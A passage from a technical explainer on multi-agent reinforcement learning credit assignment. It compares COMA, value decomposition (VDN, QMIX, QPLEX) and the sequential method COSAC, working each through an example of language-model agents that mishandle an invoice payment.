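Other algorithms later outperformed COMA. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with each algorithm tuned for each type of environment. COMA was among the weakest on most tasks and competitive on only one of the five StarCraft tasks.

COMA later did worse than the kinds of methods it had beaten in 2017. In one foraging task with three agents, independent actor-critic agents and agents with a central critic that predicted only $V$ both scored 1.00, while COMA scored 0.19. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, agents with the central $V$ critic scored 32.5 and COMA scored 1.2. Papoudakis and colleagues found very high variance in COMA's counterfactual advantage. They also suspected that the warehouse's rare rewards provided too little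 signal to train a large network on joint actions.

The simplest tests were payoff tables much like those for the failed payments. In one, from Claus and Boutilier, two agents each choose among three actions. Two of the nine combinations earn 10, a safe combination earns 2, and two others incur a penalty. When the penalty was 25 or more, all nine algorithms ended up earning about 50 points over 25 rounds, the same as always playing the safe combination. COMA's formula shows how a team gets stuck there. If the teammate always plays safe, an agent that tries for 10 on its own earns 0 instead of 2, so its advantage is negative.

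Five years later, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested eleven algorithms on purely cooperative tasks in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, and COMA was again one of the weakest overall. On a task where two agents cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen, COMA scored 0.2, while a method with a central $V$ critic scored 287. The researchers used default settings for COMA, so careful tuning might have narrowed some of these gaps. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls COMA very influential but no longer widely used, since newer methods tend to outperform it.

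### Where the noise comes from

In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) calculated how much each source of noise adds to the variance of an agent's updates. With a central critic and no baseline, the extra variance can grow in proportion to the number of teammates. COMA's baseline removes this dependence on team size but leaves the noise from the agent's own random choices, which can be large when the agent can undo its teammates' errors with a single action.

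Kuba and colleagues give an example in which an agent takes three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the critic values them at 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, so the most likely action scores −9.7. The action valued at 100 scores 88.3, but the agent takes it only one time in ten. The variance of the resulting update is 1,015. Kuba and colleagues derived a baseline that minimizes this variance by giving more weight to rare actions. In the example, that baseline is about 43.7 and reduces the variance to 673. Adding it to COMA improved results on three easy StarCraft maps.

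For the invoice team, COMA's updates are noisier than those from $Q - V$. Each update to the amount reader shifts the log-odds of a correct reading (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a correct reading to that of a wrong one). The average shift is 0.072 with either signal, but the variance is 0.047 with COMA and 0.038 with $Q - V$. COMA reduces the noise from the account picker when the reading is correct, but a rare misreading produces either no update or a very large one. In the warehouse of 100 robots, COMA's updates would be less noisy than those from $Q - V$, because the other robots' deliveries far outweigh each robot's own.

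The critic's inputs can cause a different kind of error. Amato argues that a critic that sees only the true state can be badly wrong when agents see only part of it. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for unreliable clues before opening one. The critic's input already contains the tiger's position, so its prediction does not improve when the agents listen. The agents would learn to open a door without listening first. Similarly, a critic whose input included the correct price of a telephone contract would give a checker no credit for looking it up.

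This problem is largely absent in StarCraft. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports little bias there and finds that, in some scenarios, COMA does better with a state-based critic than with a history-based one. For tasks where the agents' knowledge matters more, Amato recommends giving the critic both the state and the histories.

### Scores for the failed payments

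With a perfect critic, $Q$ is the entry in the payoff table. In the joint failure, both checkers miss the overcharge. Suppose each misses such errors 20 percent of the time. Given checker B's miss, checker A would have saved the payment by catching the overcharge, which A does 80 percent of the time. A's baseline is therefore 0.8, and its score is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. B has the same baseline and score.

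In the overdetermined failure, both agents score 0, as they did with difference rewards, because neither could have saved the payment alone.

In the mismatch failure, if the writer and the payment agent each pick cents or dollars at random, each scores −0.5, because a random choice would have matched the other agent's half the time. COMA therefore splits the blame evenly, whereas the difference reward put all of it on one agent or the other, depending on the default. But if the writer always uses cents and the payment agent always reads dollars, each agent's average result is the same as the result it got, so both score 0.

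| Failed run | Agents' habits | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure | Each checker misses 20 percent of errors | −0.8 each |
| Overdetermined failure | Any | 0 each |
| Mismatch failure | Each picks a convention at random | −0.5 each |
| Mismatch failure | Each always uses the same convention | 0 each |

As the last row shows, COMA shares a weakness with Huang's habit-based defaults. It assigns no blame for an error the agent always makes, and little for one it usually makes. A checker that misses a fraction $m$ of errors scores $-(1 - m)$ in the joint failure. If checker A misses 20 percent of errors and checker B misses 90 percent, A scores −0.8 and B scores −0.1. A developer who repaired the agent with the most blame first would begin with A, the better checker.

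Training works despite this as long as the agent sometimes does something else. In the rare cases when checker B catches an overcharge that A has missed, that action scores 0.9, which strongly reinforces it. Foerster and colleagues ensured this variation in StarCraft by forcing some random exploration, which they reduced as training went on. They also noted that COMA's updates shrink toward zero as a policy settles on one action, and counted this as a benefit because it made training more stable.

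Comparing an action with the agent's own average has a serious drawback for diagnosis. An agent that always gives the same response to the same input would score exactly 0 in every run, whether the run went well or badly. Developers often want their agents to be this predictable, and if one has a fault, they would want the score to reveal it.

### When agents take turns

COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed. This makes sense when all agents act at the same time, because none can react to a choice it has not seen. In most language-model teams, later agents read what earlier ones wrote, so a different message might have led them to act differently.

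Suppose the writer puts "$480.00" in 70 percent of its messages and "48000", with no unit, in the rest. The payment agent always pays correctly after reading "$480.00". After reading "48000", it correctly assumes cents in one run out of five and otherwise sends $48,000. Its action in a trace is the transfer itself, whereas in the payoff table it was a way of reading figures, which the agent could choose without seeing the message.

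In the failed run, the writer puts "48000" and the payment agent sends $48,000. With the transfer held fixed, the payment is wrong whatever the writer wrote, so COMA gives the writer zero credit. In a successful run, the transfer of $480 is right whatever the writer wrote, so the writer again gets zero credit. The writer would never learn to include the dollar sign, although doing so would prevent every failure.

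This shows that the proof above fails for teams that take turns, because it assumes that agent $i$'s action still follows its usual probabilities when the teammates' actions are fixed. Here, a transfer of $48,000 means the writer must have put "48000". The baseline therefore depends indirectly on the writer's action, and subtracting it removes the signal the writer needed.

The remedy is to fix only what came earlier. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, which presents a training method for teams that act in a fixed order, define the score of the $k$-th agent as

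$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}]$$

where $R$ is the team reward. This is the expected reward just after agent $k$ has acted, minus the expected reward just before. The second term averages over everything agent $k$ might have done and over how the later agents would have responded to each possibility. Deshmukh and colleagues call this approach the Sequential Aristocrat Utility. Its baseline depends only on earlier actions, so the proof works again. They also show that, of all such baselines, this one gives the smallest signal on average, measured by its square after averaging over the later agents' responses.

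Before the writer acts, the expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. After it writes "48000", the expected reward is 0.2, so the writer scores 0.2 − 0.76 = −0.56. The payment agent then sends $48,000 and scores 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The last agent in a sequence always gets the same score as it would from COMA, because no agent acts after it. The trace doesn't include the expected rewards, so a developer would have to estimate them with a critic or by continuing the run many times from each point.

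These scores also add up to the whole difference between the expected and actual rewards, here −0.76 for the writer and the payment agent together. Kuba and colleagues had already proved that this holds for agents taken in any order, because each term cancels part of the next, leaving only the final value minus the initial one. COMA's scores need not add up to that difference. In the joint failure they total −1.6, although the checkers' expected reward was only 0.96.

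The order of the agents now affects the blame, even if neither reacts to the other. If checker A goes first in the joint failure, the expected reward drops from 0.96 to 0.8 when A misses the error, then from 0.8 to 0 when B misses it too, so A scores −0.16 and B scores −0.8. If the amount reader goes first in the overdetermined failure, its misreading lowers the expected reward from 0.72 to 0, so it scores −0.72. The account picker scores 0 because the payment was already lost. Reversing the order would reverse the blame in both cases. The scores work like a graded version of the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which places blame at the point where failure became inevitable.

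Taking turns into account does not solve the problem of consistent errors. If the writer never includes a unit, the expected reward is 0.2 both before and after its message, so the writer scores 0. Deshmukh and colleagues' definition allows the average to use probabilities other than the agent's own, although they always use the agent's own. A developer could instead use the probabilities of a competent writer that always writes "$480.00", and the faulty writer would then score 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. But the developer would first have to decide what a competent writer does, which amounts to choosing a default action by hand.

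## Value decomposition: splitting the team's value into one value per agent

Value decomposition builds the team's value from one part per agent. Each agent has its own network, which gives a number to every action that agent could take. A mixing rule combines the numbers for the actions the agents took into one prediction. Training compares only this prediction with the team reward, so the agents' individual numbers have no targets of their own. Difference rewards and COMA instead start from a value for the whole joint action and measure how it changes when one agent's action changes.

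This design is used mainly so that agents can act separately after training. A team usually has too many joint actions to search at every step, and each agent may see only part of the state. If the mixing rule has the right form, each agent can pick whichever of its own actions has the highest value.

### A sum of separate values

The simplest mixing rule is addition. DeepMind researchers introduced it for neural networks in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, and the method is usually called VDN. With $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history, it assumes that

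$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The agents can act separately because raising one term of the sum always raises the total by the same amount, whatever the other terms are. The sum also reduces the computation needed for training. VDN uses Q-learning, in which the target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the highest value available at the next step. The program can find that highest value by maximizing each term separately.

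The researchers also wanted to prevent the "lazy agent" problem. For example, if two soccer players learn from the team's goals and one becomes the better scorer, the team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting. In two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than a single central learner or independent learners.

A more general condition describes every mixing rule that allows separate action. Researchers call it Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

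$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big)$$

Under the IGM condition, the agents' individual best choices together form the team's best joint action. The condition is meant to make a central coordinator unnecessary after training. *Dual Self-Awareness Value Decomposition Framework without IGM for Cooperative MARL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) credits QTRAN with first stating it formally. The condition applies to the learned value $Q_{\text{tot}}$, so if that value is wrong, the agents can satisfy IGM and still choose a bad joint action.

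### Per-agent values are fixed only up to a constant

It is tempting to read $Q_i$ as agent $i$'s contribution. The VDN researchers did not require this, and placed no constraint on the terms that would make them values of any particular reward. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out what the terms are. They assumed that the agents choose independently of one another given the state, and that every joint action has some chance of appearing in the data. For a task with one step and a fully visible state, the sum that best fits the rewards by least squares has the terms

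$$Q_i(a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[r(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i)\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[r(\mathbf{a})\big] + w_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 0$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. The first part is the average team reward when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, with the teammates behaving as they do in the data. The second subtracts most of the overall average. Wang and colleagues call this an implicit form of counterfactual credit assignment and compare it to COMA. One difference is what happens to the teammates' actions, which COMA holds at what they did in this run and the additive fit averages over. Another is the factor $(n-1)/n$. If every joint action earned the same reward, COMA would give each agent 0, while the additive fit would give each agent an equal share of the reward.

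The $w_i$ are arbitrary constants. Suppose the amount reader and the account picker each err 20 percent of the time, independently. The overall average reward is 0.64, and a correct action by either agent earns 0.8 on average. If both constants are zero, each agent's value is 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 for a correct action and 0 − 0.32 = −0.32 for an error. Both agents have a value of −0.32 in the overdetermined failure.

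Adding 0.5 to all of the amount reader's values and subtracting 0.5 from all of the account picker's leaves every sum unchanged, so the fit is equally good and both agents still prefer the same actions. But in the failed run, the amount reader's value is now 0.18 and the account picker's is −0.82. A developer comparing the two would conclude that the account picker was mostly at fault, or the amount reader if the constants were swapped. Only differences between one agent's own values have a fixed meaning. For an error, that difference is −0.32 − 0.48 = −0.8, whatever the constants.

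### The failed payments under an additive fit

An agent's score can therefore be the value of the action it took minus the value of the action it should have taken. This score is the difference reward, computed from the fitted team value instead of the true one.

If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the best additive fit for the joint failure predicts 1.25 when both checkers catch the error, 0.75 when one does and 0.25 when neither does. For the overdetermined failure, it predicts 0.75 when both agents are right, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. In both cases, each agent's error lowers the prediction by 0.5. If each agent instead errs independently 20 percent of the time, the size of this reduction differs between the two cases.

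| Failed run | All joint actions equally common | Each agent errs 20 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure | −0.5 each | −0.2 each |
| Overdetermined failure | −0.5 each | −0.8 each |

The two columns have the same failed runs and payoff tables, and differ only in the other runs in the data. In the joint failure, an agent's error matters only when its teammate also makes an error, so an agent with a reliable teammate gets little blame. In the overdetermined failure, an error matters only when the teammate is right, so an agent gets more blame if its teammate is reliable.

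The charge depends on the teammate's error rate and not on the agent's own. COMA did the reverse, so it gave little blame to an agent for an error it usually makes. But the additive fit still puts more blame on the better checker. If checker A misses 20 percent of errors and checker B misses 90 percent, A scores −0.9 and B scores −0.2. A developer would again start with A, because the team relies mostly on A to catch errors.

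The nonzero scores in the overdetermined failure come from a misprediction, whereas difference rewards and COMA both gave 0 to two agents that had made plain mistakes. With all joint actions equally common, the fit predicts that correcting the amount would raise the reward from −0.25 to 0.25, but the payment would still have failed. The score correctly describes the average reward lost by misreading a sum across many runs, not the effect of the mistake in this run. A developer deciding which agent to improve might want that average.

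More data would not remove the misprediction. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a one-step game in which VDN converges to a function that is wrong by 8 at every joint action. The two fits above are wrong by 0.25 in every cell, and the error is larger for the mismatch table. When all joint actions are equally common, each convention in that table succeeds half the time whichever agent uses it, so the best additive fit predicts 0.5 for every joint action. Switching either agent's choice does not change the prediction, so both agents score 0.

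That zero also depends on the data. If the payment agent reads dollars in 70 percent of runs and the writer uses cents and dollars equally often, the writer's average reward is 0.3 for cents and 0.7 for dollars. The writer then scores −0.4 for using cents, and the payment agent still scores 0.

These figures all assume that agents err independently, which is not true of agents that read the same blurred scan or each other's messages. Wang and colleagues think a general formula without this assumption is unlikely. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN's credit as depending on how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. An agent whose message predicts failure without causing it, such as one that flags blurred scans, could therefore get a low value.

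The choice of data also affects training. In a two-state example from Wang and colleagues, VDN's values grew without limit when the data came from uniformly random actions and the discount factor was above 0.8. The values stayed stable when the agents collected data mostly by following their current policies. On nine StarCraft II maps with fixed datasets, VDN performed poorly, while two methods with more flexible mixing rules did well.

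### QMIX: any mixture that never decreases

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that separate action does not require a sum. It is enough that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \text{ for every } i$$

This monotonicity constraint is meant to let each agent choose its action separately while allowing richer combinations of the agents' values than addition. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), which uses the same constraint in a team of language models, gives a short argument for why it works. If one agent in any joint action switches to the action with its highest value, the team's value cannot fall. The same is true as each of the other agents switches in turn, so the final joint action is at least as good as the original. Because this holds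 for any starting joint action, the agents' individually highest-valued actions together form a best joint action.

In QMIX, the mixing function $f_s$ is a small neural network with no negative weights. A second network takes the true state as input and produces those weights, so an agent can matter a lot in one state and little in another. The agents do not need the mixing network after training.

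A two-step game shows how the extra freedom can help. In the first step, one agent chooses whether both agents will play a safe game that always pays 7 or a risky one that pays 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The best additive fit to the risky game gives 6.5 for its best outcome. VDN learned 6.51, so it chose the safe game, while QMIX learned 8.00 and chose the risky one. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same game and explains that VDN fails because addition can't attribute the benefit of coordination to individual agents.

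Rashid and colleagues also compared the methods on six StarCraft II battle maps, with 20 runs each. QMIX performed best overall. On two maps with mixed unit types, VDN did worse than a hand-written rule that attacks the nearest enemy. Versions of QMIX without the state input did about as well as VDN on those maps, so a flexible mixture helped little unless it could also change with the state.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies the method to language-model teams. It mixes the agents' values with a QMIX network, so that at deployment each agent can choose its own action and their combined actions still maximize the learned team value.

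A monotonic mixture can represent two of the payment tables exactly. Each agent gets a value of 1 for a correct action and 0 for an error. The mixture takes the larger of the two values for the joint failure and the smaller for the overdetermined failure. These exact fits again give the same scores as difference rewards, which are −1 for each checker in the joint failure and 0 for both agents in the overdetermined one. The amount reader and the account picker therefore get no blame, although the less accurate additive fit assigned them some.

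QMIX can't represent the mismatch table. As Rashid and colleagues note, a monotonic mixture can't represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. If the writer's value for cents is higher than its value for dollars, the mixture has to predict that cents are at least as good whichever convention the payment agent uses. When all four joint actions are equally common, four different monotonic fits tie for the smallest squared error, and each makes a different pair of choices look best. In the failed run, the writer uses cents and the payment agent reads dollars. Each agent's score is the predicted value of that run minus the predicted value if that agent had switched conventions.

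| Pair that looks best to the agents | Predicted values | Writer's score | Payment agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use cents | 1 for this pair, 0.33 for the rest | 0 | −0.67 |
| Both use dollars | 1 for this pair, 0.33 for the rest | −0.67 | 0 |
| Writer cents, payment agent dollars | 0 for writer dollars with payment agent cents, 0.67 for the rest | 0 | 0 |
| Writer dollars, payment agent cents | 0 for writer cents with payment agent dollars, 0.67 for the rest | −0.67 | −0.67 |

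All four fit the data equally well, so the network's random starting weights or the order of the training examples could determine whether the writer, the payment agent, both or neither appears to be at fault. The consequences are milder for training. Two of the fits lead the agents to agree on a convention, and the other two lead them into a mismatch that would soon show up as low reward in new data.

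### QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX

Several methods are designed to represent more tables while keeping IGM. QTRAN learns a separate, unrestricted team value and adds penalties that push the agents' values to agree with it. Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixture but gives less weight to errors on joint actions that look unpromising, so that it fits the best ones well. QPLEX divides the team's value into a value for the state and an advantage for the joint action, and requires only the advantage to be monotonic. In principle, it can represent every function that satisfies IGM.

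Training may not find the right answer even when a method can represent it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied which joint actions these methods can settle on. They call a joint action a stable point if a method that currently prefers it would still prefer it after refitting its values. For weighted QMIX, they constructed a table whose best joint action is not a stable point at any weighting. QPLEX keeps the best joint action once it has found it, but it can also stay at several worse ones. Their method trains in rounds. After each round, it sets the reward of every joint action no better than the current choice to zero, so that only better ones stand out in the next round.

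Xu and colleagues gave up IGM altogether. Without it, finding the best joint action is intractable in general, so each agent has a second network that proposes actions. Their method samples a limited number of joint actions from these proposals, finds the one with the highest team value and trains the agents to imitate it.

### Removing the constraint from QMIX

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler approach, allowing negative weights in QMIX's mixing network and leaving the rest of the architecture unchanged.

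This should cause a problem, because an unconstrained mixing network can reproduce a payoff table from almost any set of individual values. For the overdetermined table, it could give the amount reader a higher value for a wrong sum than for a right one and still predict every reward correctly, by treating high values from that agent as bad. The amount reader would then misread every invoice if it followed its own values. Hu and colleagues prove that when the agents explore uniformly at random, infinitely many perfect fits exist and some of them have this defect.

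They argue that ordinary exploration removes it. In practice, agents mostly take the actions they currently value most and only sometimes act at random, so the data change as the values change. Hu and colleagues model training as continuous gradient descent on the prediction error. They state a theorem that perfect fits are stable if they satisfy IGM and unstable if they violate it, in which case a small disturbance sends training away from them.

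The part of that theorem about instability can't hold for the error they define. That error is a sum of squared errors with positive weights, so it is never below zero, and a perfect fit minimizes it. Training that only reduces the error therefore couldn't move away from a perfect fit. If unconstrained mixing works, it is probably because of the path training takes before it fits the rewards.

The experiments suggest that it works. In one game with two agents and three actions each, the pair (A, A) earns 12, A combined with any other action earns −12, and the remaining pairs earn 0. QMIX learned a value of −12 for (A, A) and chose a pair that earns 0. The unconstrained version learned the correct value for every pair and chose (A, A). In a second game, any pair that includes C earns 10 and (A, A) earns 12. QMIX chose a pair that earns 10, and the unconstrained version again chose (A, A).

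The unconstrained version also did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft II maps and three simulated football tasks, with five runs each. But it had two other changes in these tests: a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and an update rule that looks ahead using the next joint action the team took rather than the highest predicted value, which is unreliable when IGM may not hold. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the constraint.

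Removing the constraints on the mixing network makes the individual values even harder to interpret for diagnosis, because a high value no longer has to mean a good action. A developer could still change one agent's action at a time and see how the predicted team value changes. This amounts to using the mixing network as a critic to compute difference rewards.

### COSAC: an additive fit for agents that take turns

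Deshmukh and colleagues returned to additive decomposition in COSAC, their method for teams that take turns. COSAC estimates the turn-by-turn scores from the previous section, which measure how each action changes the expected reward. It needs no critic and only one reward per recorded run.

The team first completes a batch of runs. For each run, the program writes a row of zeros and ones that marks which action each agent took. Stacking the rows gives a matrix $\Psi$, and the rewards form a vector $\mathbf{r}$. A single ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large values, then gives every agent a value for each of its actions:

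$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\varphi}} = (\lambda I + \Psi^{\top}\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^{\top}\mathbf{r}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ also determines the arbitrary constants. Adding a constant to one agent's values and subtracting it from another's changes the size of the values but not the predictions, and the penalty selects the smallest values. This makes the solution unique, but it doesn't make comparisons between agents more meaningful.

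Write $a_{<k}$ for the actions before agent $k$'s turn and $a_{\le k}$ for those up to and including it. The values of earlier agents cancel, which leaves two parts:

$$\hat{A}_k = \underbrace{\hat{\varphi}_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\varphi}_k \mid a_{<k}\big]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>k}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\varphi}_j \mid a_{\le k}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\varphi}_j \mid a_{<k}\big]\Big)}_{\text{downstream effect}}$$

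The direct effect compares the agent's action with the agent's own average. The downstream effect is the change in what later agents are likely to do. To estimate it, the program has the later agents continue from the recorded messages several times and looks up the fitted values of their new actions. These continuations take computing time but need no new rewards.

The example of the writer that put "48000" instead of "$480.00" shows why the second part matters. The reward depends only on the transfer, so with enough data the fit gives a $480 transfer a value 1 higher than a $48,000 transfer. It gives the writer's two formats equal values, so the writer's direct effect is 0. But the writer's message reduces the chance of a correct transfer from 0.76 to 0.2, so its downstream effect, and therefore its total score, is −0.56. The payment agent has a direct effect of −0.2.

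This works perfectly because the reward in the example is additive. When it is not, the fit has an error $\varepsilon$ for each joint action, and Deshmukh and colleagues prove a limit on how far the score can then be from the true one:

$$|\text{bias}_k| \le \mathbb{E}[\delta_k] + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty\, D_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the most that the fit's error can change when agent $k$ alone changes its action. The second term is the largest error for any joint action, $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty$, times $D_k$, which measures how strongly agent $k$ can influence later agents. When agent $k$ switches from one action to another, the probabilities of the later agents' joint actions can change, and $D_k$ is the largest sum of the absolute changes that any switch can cause. Both terms are zero when the reward is additive and the regression recovers it exactly.

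When all joint actions in the overdetermined table are equally common and neither agent reacts to the other, the additive fit is off by 0.25 in every cell. The error changes sign when one agent changes its action, so the limit is 0.5. If the amount reader goes first, its score of −0.25 for a misreading is exactly right. The account picker should then score 0 because the payment is already lost, but the additive fit gives it −0.25.

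### How well COSAC's credits work

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on artificial games in which they could calculate the true scores. With 16 agents and an additive reward, its squared error was about 30 times smaller than that of MA-GRPO, a method that gives every agent the same score from the team reward. Adding interactions between pairs of agents made COSAC's estimates less accurate, but they were still the most accurate of the four methods tested. More accurate credit did not help small teams learn. MA-GRPO did slightly better with two agents, and COSAC did better only as the team grew.

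In a separate game, called the XOR game, the reward is not additive at all. Two agents each choose one of four numbered actions, and the second sees the first's choice. They earn 1 if the sum of their numbers is even and −1 if it is odd, plus noise. This is the mismatch table with more actions, since neither agent's number is good or bad alone. The researchers fitted the rewards of 64 runs twice, once with a value for each agent's action and once with a value for every pair of actions also added. They repeated this for 200 random pairs of policies.

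| Measure in the XOR game | Separate values only | With pairwise values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward variance explained in new runs (R²) | 0.184 | 0.643 |
| Squared error of the first agent's score | 0.240 | 0.106 |
| Squared error of the second agent's score | 1.742 | 0.643 |
| Shortfall from the best reward during training | 0.144 | 0.084 |

MA-GRPO had a shortfall of 0.104, so the purely additive version of COSAC learned worse than a method that did not separate the agents. Pairwise values made the estimates worse in a game with a purely additive reward, where they aren't needed. They lowered R² from 0.707 to 0.682 and raised the squared error of the second agent's score from 0.026 to 0.099. The number of pairwise values also grows quickly. Four agents with eight actions each need 32 single-agent values but 384 pairwise ones. Each pair's value must still be divided between its two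 agents, and COSAC's turn-by-turn comparison divides it according to who acted first.

The first test with language models used ten multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. Four small Qwen3 models answered in turn, each reading the earlier answers and reasoning. When the reward required a correct consensus, COSAC averaged 0.721 over training and MA-GRPO averaged 0.663, so COSAC's shortfall from a perfect score was 17 percent smaller. When the reward was the share of agents with the right answer, MA-GRPO finished slightly higher, at 0.922 to COSAC's 0.903, though the error bars overlapped. The researchers had chosen questions on which the agents at first disagreed and had room to improve, and each team trained repeatedly on a single question. The test therefore measured how fast a team learns one answer, and it provides little evidence about how well the team would answer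 new questions.

In one recorded run, the question asked which material will spread out to fill a larger container, and the correct answer was air. The four agents chose air, water, water and air. MA-GRPO gave each agent a credit of −0.016. COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138, so the agents that answered correctly got positive credit and the others got negative credit. But the first agent had written that only a solid expands to fill space. COSAC could not penalize this error because its regression used only the letter of each answer.

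The second test was a team of four that wrote short Python programs for ten tasks from the MBPP benchmark. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked in sequence, and the reward was the share of unit tests the final program passed. COSAC averaged 0.948 over training and MA-GRPO 0.867, so COSAC's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was 61 percent smaller. One task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81 percent of the gain. Without that task, the shortfall was 24 percent smaller, and COSAC did better on three of the remaining nine tasks, worse on four and equally well on two. In 22 of the 30 pairs of training runs, both methods ended with the same reward. COSAC also used a learning rate four times as high, to compensate for its smaller credits, and neither method was tuned for these tasks.

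Plans and reviews have no answer letter to use as an action, so the program converted each message into a list of numbers with a small language model and sorted each agent's messages by similarity into four to eight groups, which served as the actions. The regression then gave a value to each group and each pair of groups. If a reviewer overlooks a bug in a message that otherwise resembles its good reviews, the message falls into the same group as those reviews and gets the same value.

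## What a blame score needs that a learning signal does not

Difference rewards, COMA and value decomposition all produce a number for each agent, and some of these numbers train teams well. A developer might hope that a method with good training results would also give trustworthy blame scores for a failed run. This doesn't follow, even with a perfect critic and unlimited data. The argument has four premises:

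1. Training changes an agent's policy only through comparisons between that agent's own actions.
2. Adding the same amount to the scores of all of an agent's actions leaves those comparisons alone, so the agent's expected update stays the same.
3. The amount can be different for every agent, and it can vary with the situation and with what the teammates did.
4. Blame for a failed run depends on how the agents' scores compare with each other or with zero, and the added amounts change both.

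Many sets of scores therefore train a team in the same direction but assign blame to different agents, and training results can't show which set is right.

Adding an amount that depends only on the state and the teammates' actions to an agent's learning signal leaves the average update unchanged. Kuba and colleagues state the proof for COMA's baseline in this general form. Changing the default in a difference reward adds an amount of this kind. In a team that takes turns, the amount may depend only on what happened before the agent acted.

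### Equivalent training, different verdicts

In the joint failure, both checkers miss an overcharge, and each scores −1 if the default is to catch it. Suppose the designer keeps that default for checker A but gives checker B the null default, which is to do nothing. B's default is now a miss, because a checker that does nothing can't catch the overcharge.

| Checker A | Checker B | B's score, default "catch" | B's score, default "miss" |
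|---|---|---|---|
| Catches | Catches | 0 | 0 |
| Catches | Misses | 0 | 0 |
| Misses | Catches | 0 | 1 |
| Misses | Misses | −1 | 0 |

When A has missed the overcharge, B scores 1 higher for catching it than for missing it in both columns. If each checker misses 20 percent of errors, B's average update raises the log-odds of a catch by 0.032 with either default. But switching B's default changes the scores for the failed run from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0). Using the null default for both checkers would make the scores (0, 0), and the team would still learn the same thing on average.

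The signals do differ in noise. The variance of B's update is about 0.025 with "catch" as the default and 0.005 with "miss", so a designer who cared only about training would have a reason to choose "miss", the default that clears B. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* simulated people choosing formats for home music systems and found that a default of choosing no format did much worse than one of choosing every format.

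No such change affects the difference between the scores of two actions by the same agent, so a developer could measure blame relative to the correct action, as with the additive fit. A score of zero would then mean that an agent took the correct action. But someone has to specify what the correct action was, and the agents' scores may still not add up to what the team lost.

### When difference rewards add up

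Take two agents with real actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and default actions $c_1$ and $c_2$. Their difference rewards, and the team's total loss relative to the defaults, are

$$D_1 = r(a_1,a_2) - r(c_1,a_2), \qquad D_2 = r(a_1,a_2) - r(a_1,c_2), \qquad L = r(a_1,a_2) - r(c_1,c_2)$$

Subtracting the loss from the sum of the two scores gives

$$D_1 + D_2 - L = r(a_1,a_2) - r(c_1,a_2) - r(a_1,c_2) + r(c_1,c_2) = I$$

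$I$ is the interaction term, the part of the outcome that depends on the combination of the agents' actions rather than on either action alone. Difference rewards add up if and only if $I$ is zero. If the team reward is a sum of one term per agent, $I$ is zero for any choice of actions and defaults.

In the joint failure, the interaction term is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The two scores sum to −2, although the team lost only 1, because each checker receives the whole loss. In the overdetermined failure, where both the sum and the account are wrong, the term is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The scores sum to 0, but the team again lost 1.

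With more agents, groups of three or more can have interactions of their own. Let $v(S)$ be the team reward when the agents in group $S$ take their real actions and everyone else takes the default. The interaction $m(S)$ of a group is the change it causes, $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, minus the effects $m(T)$ of all the smaller groups and single agents inside it. An agent's difference reward includes the full interaction of every group it belongs to, so a pair's interaction counts twice in the sum and a trio's three times. The loss includes each only once, which gives

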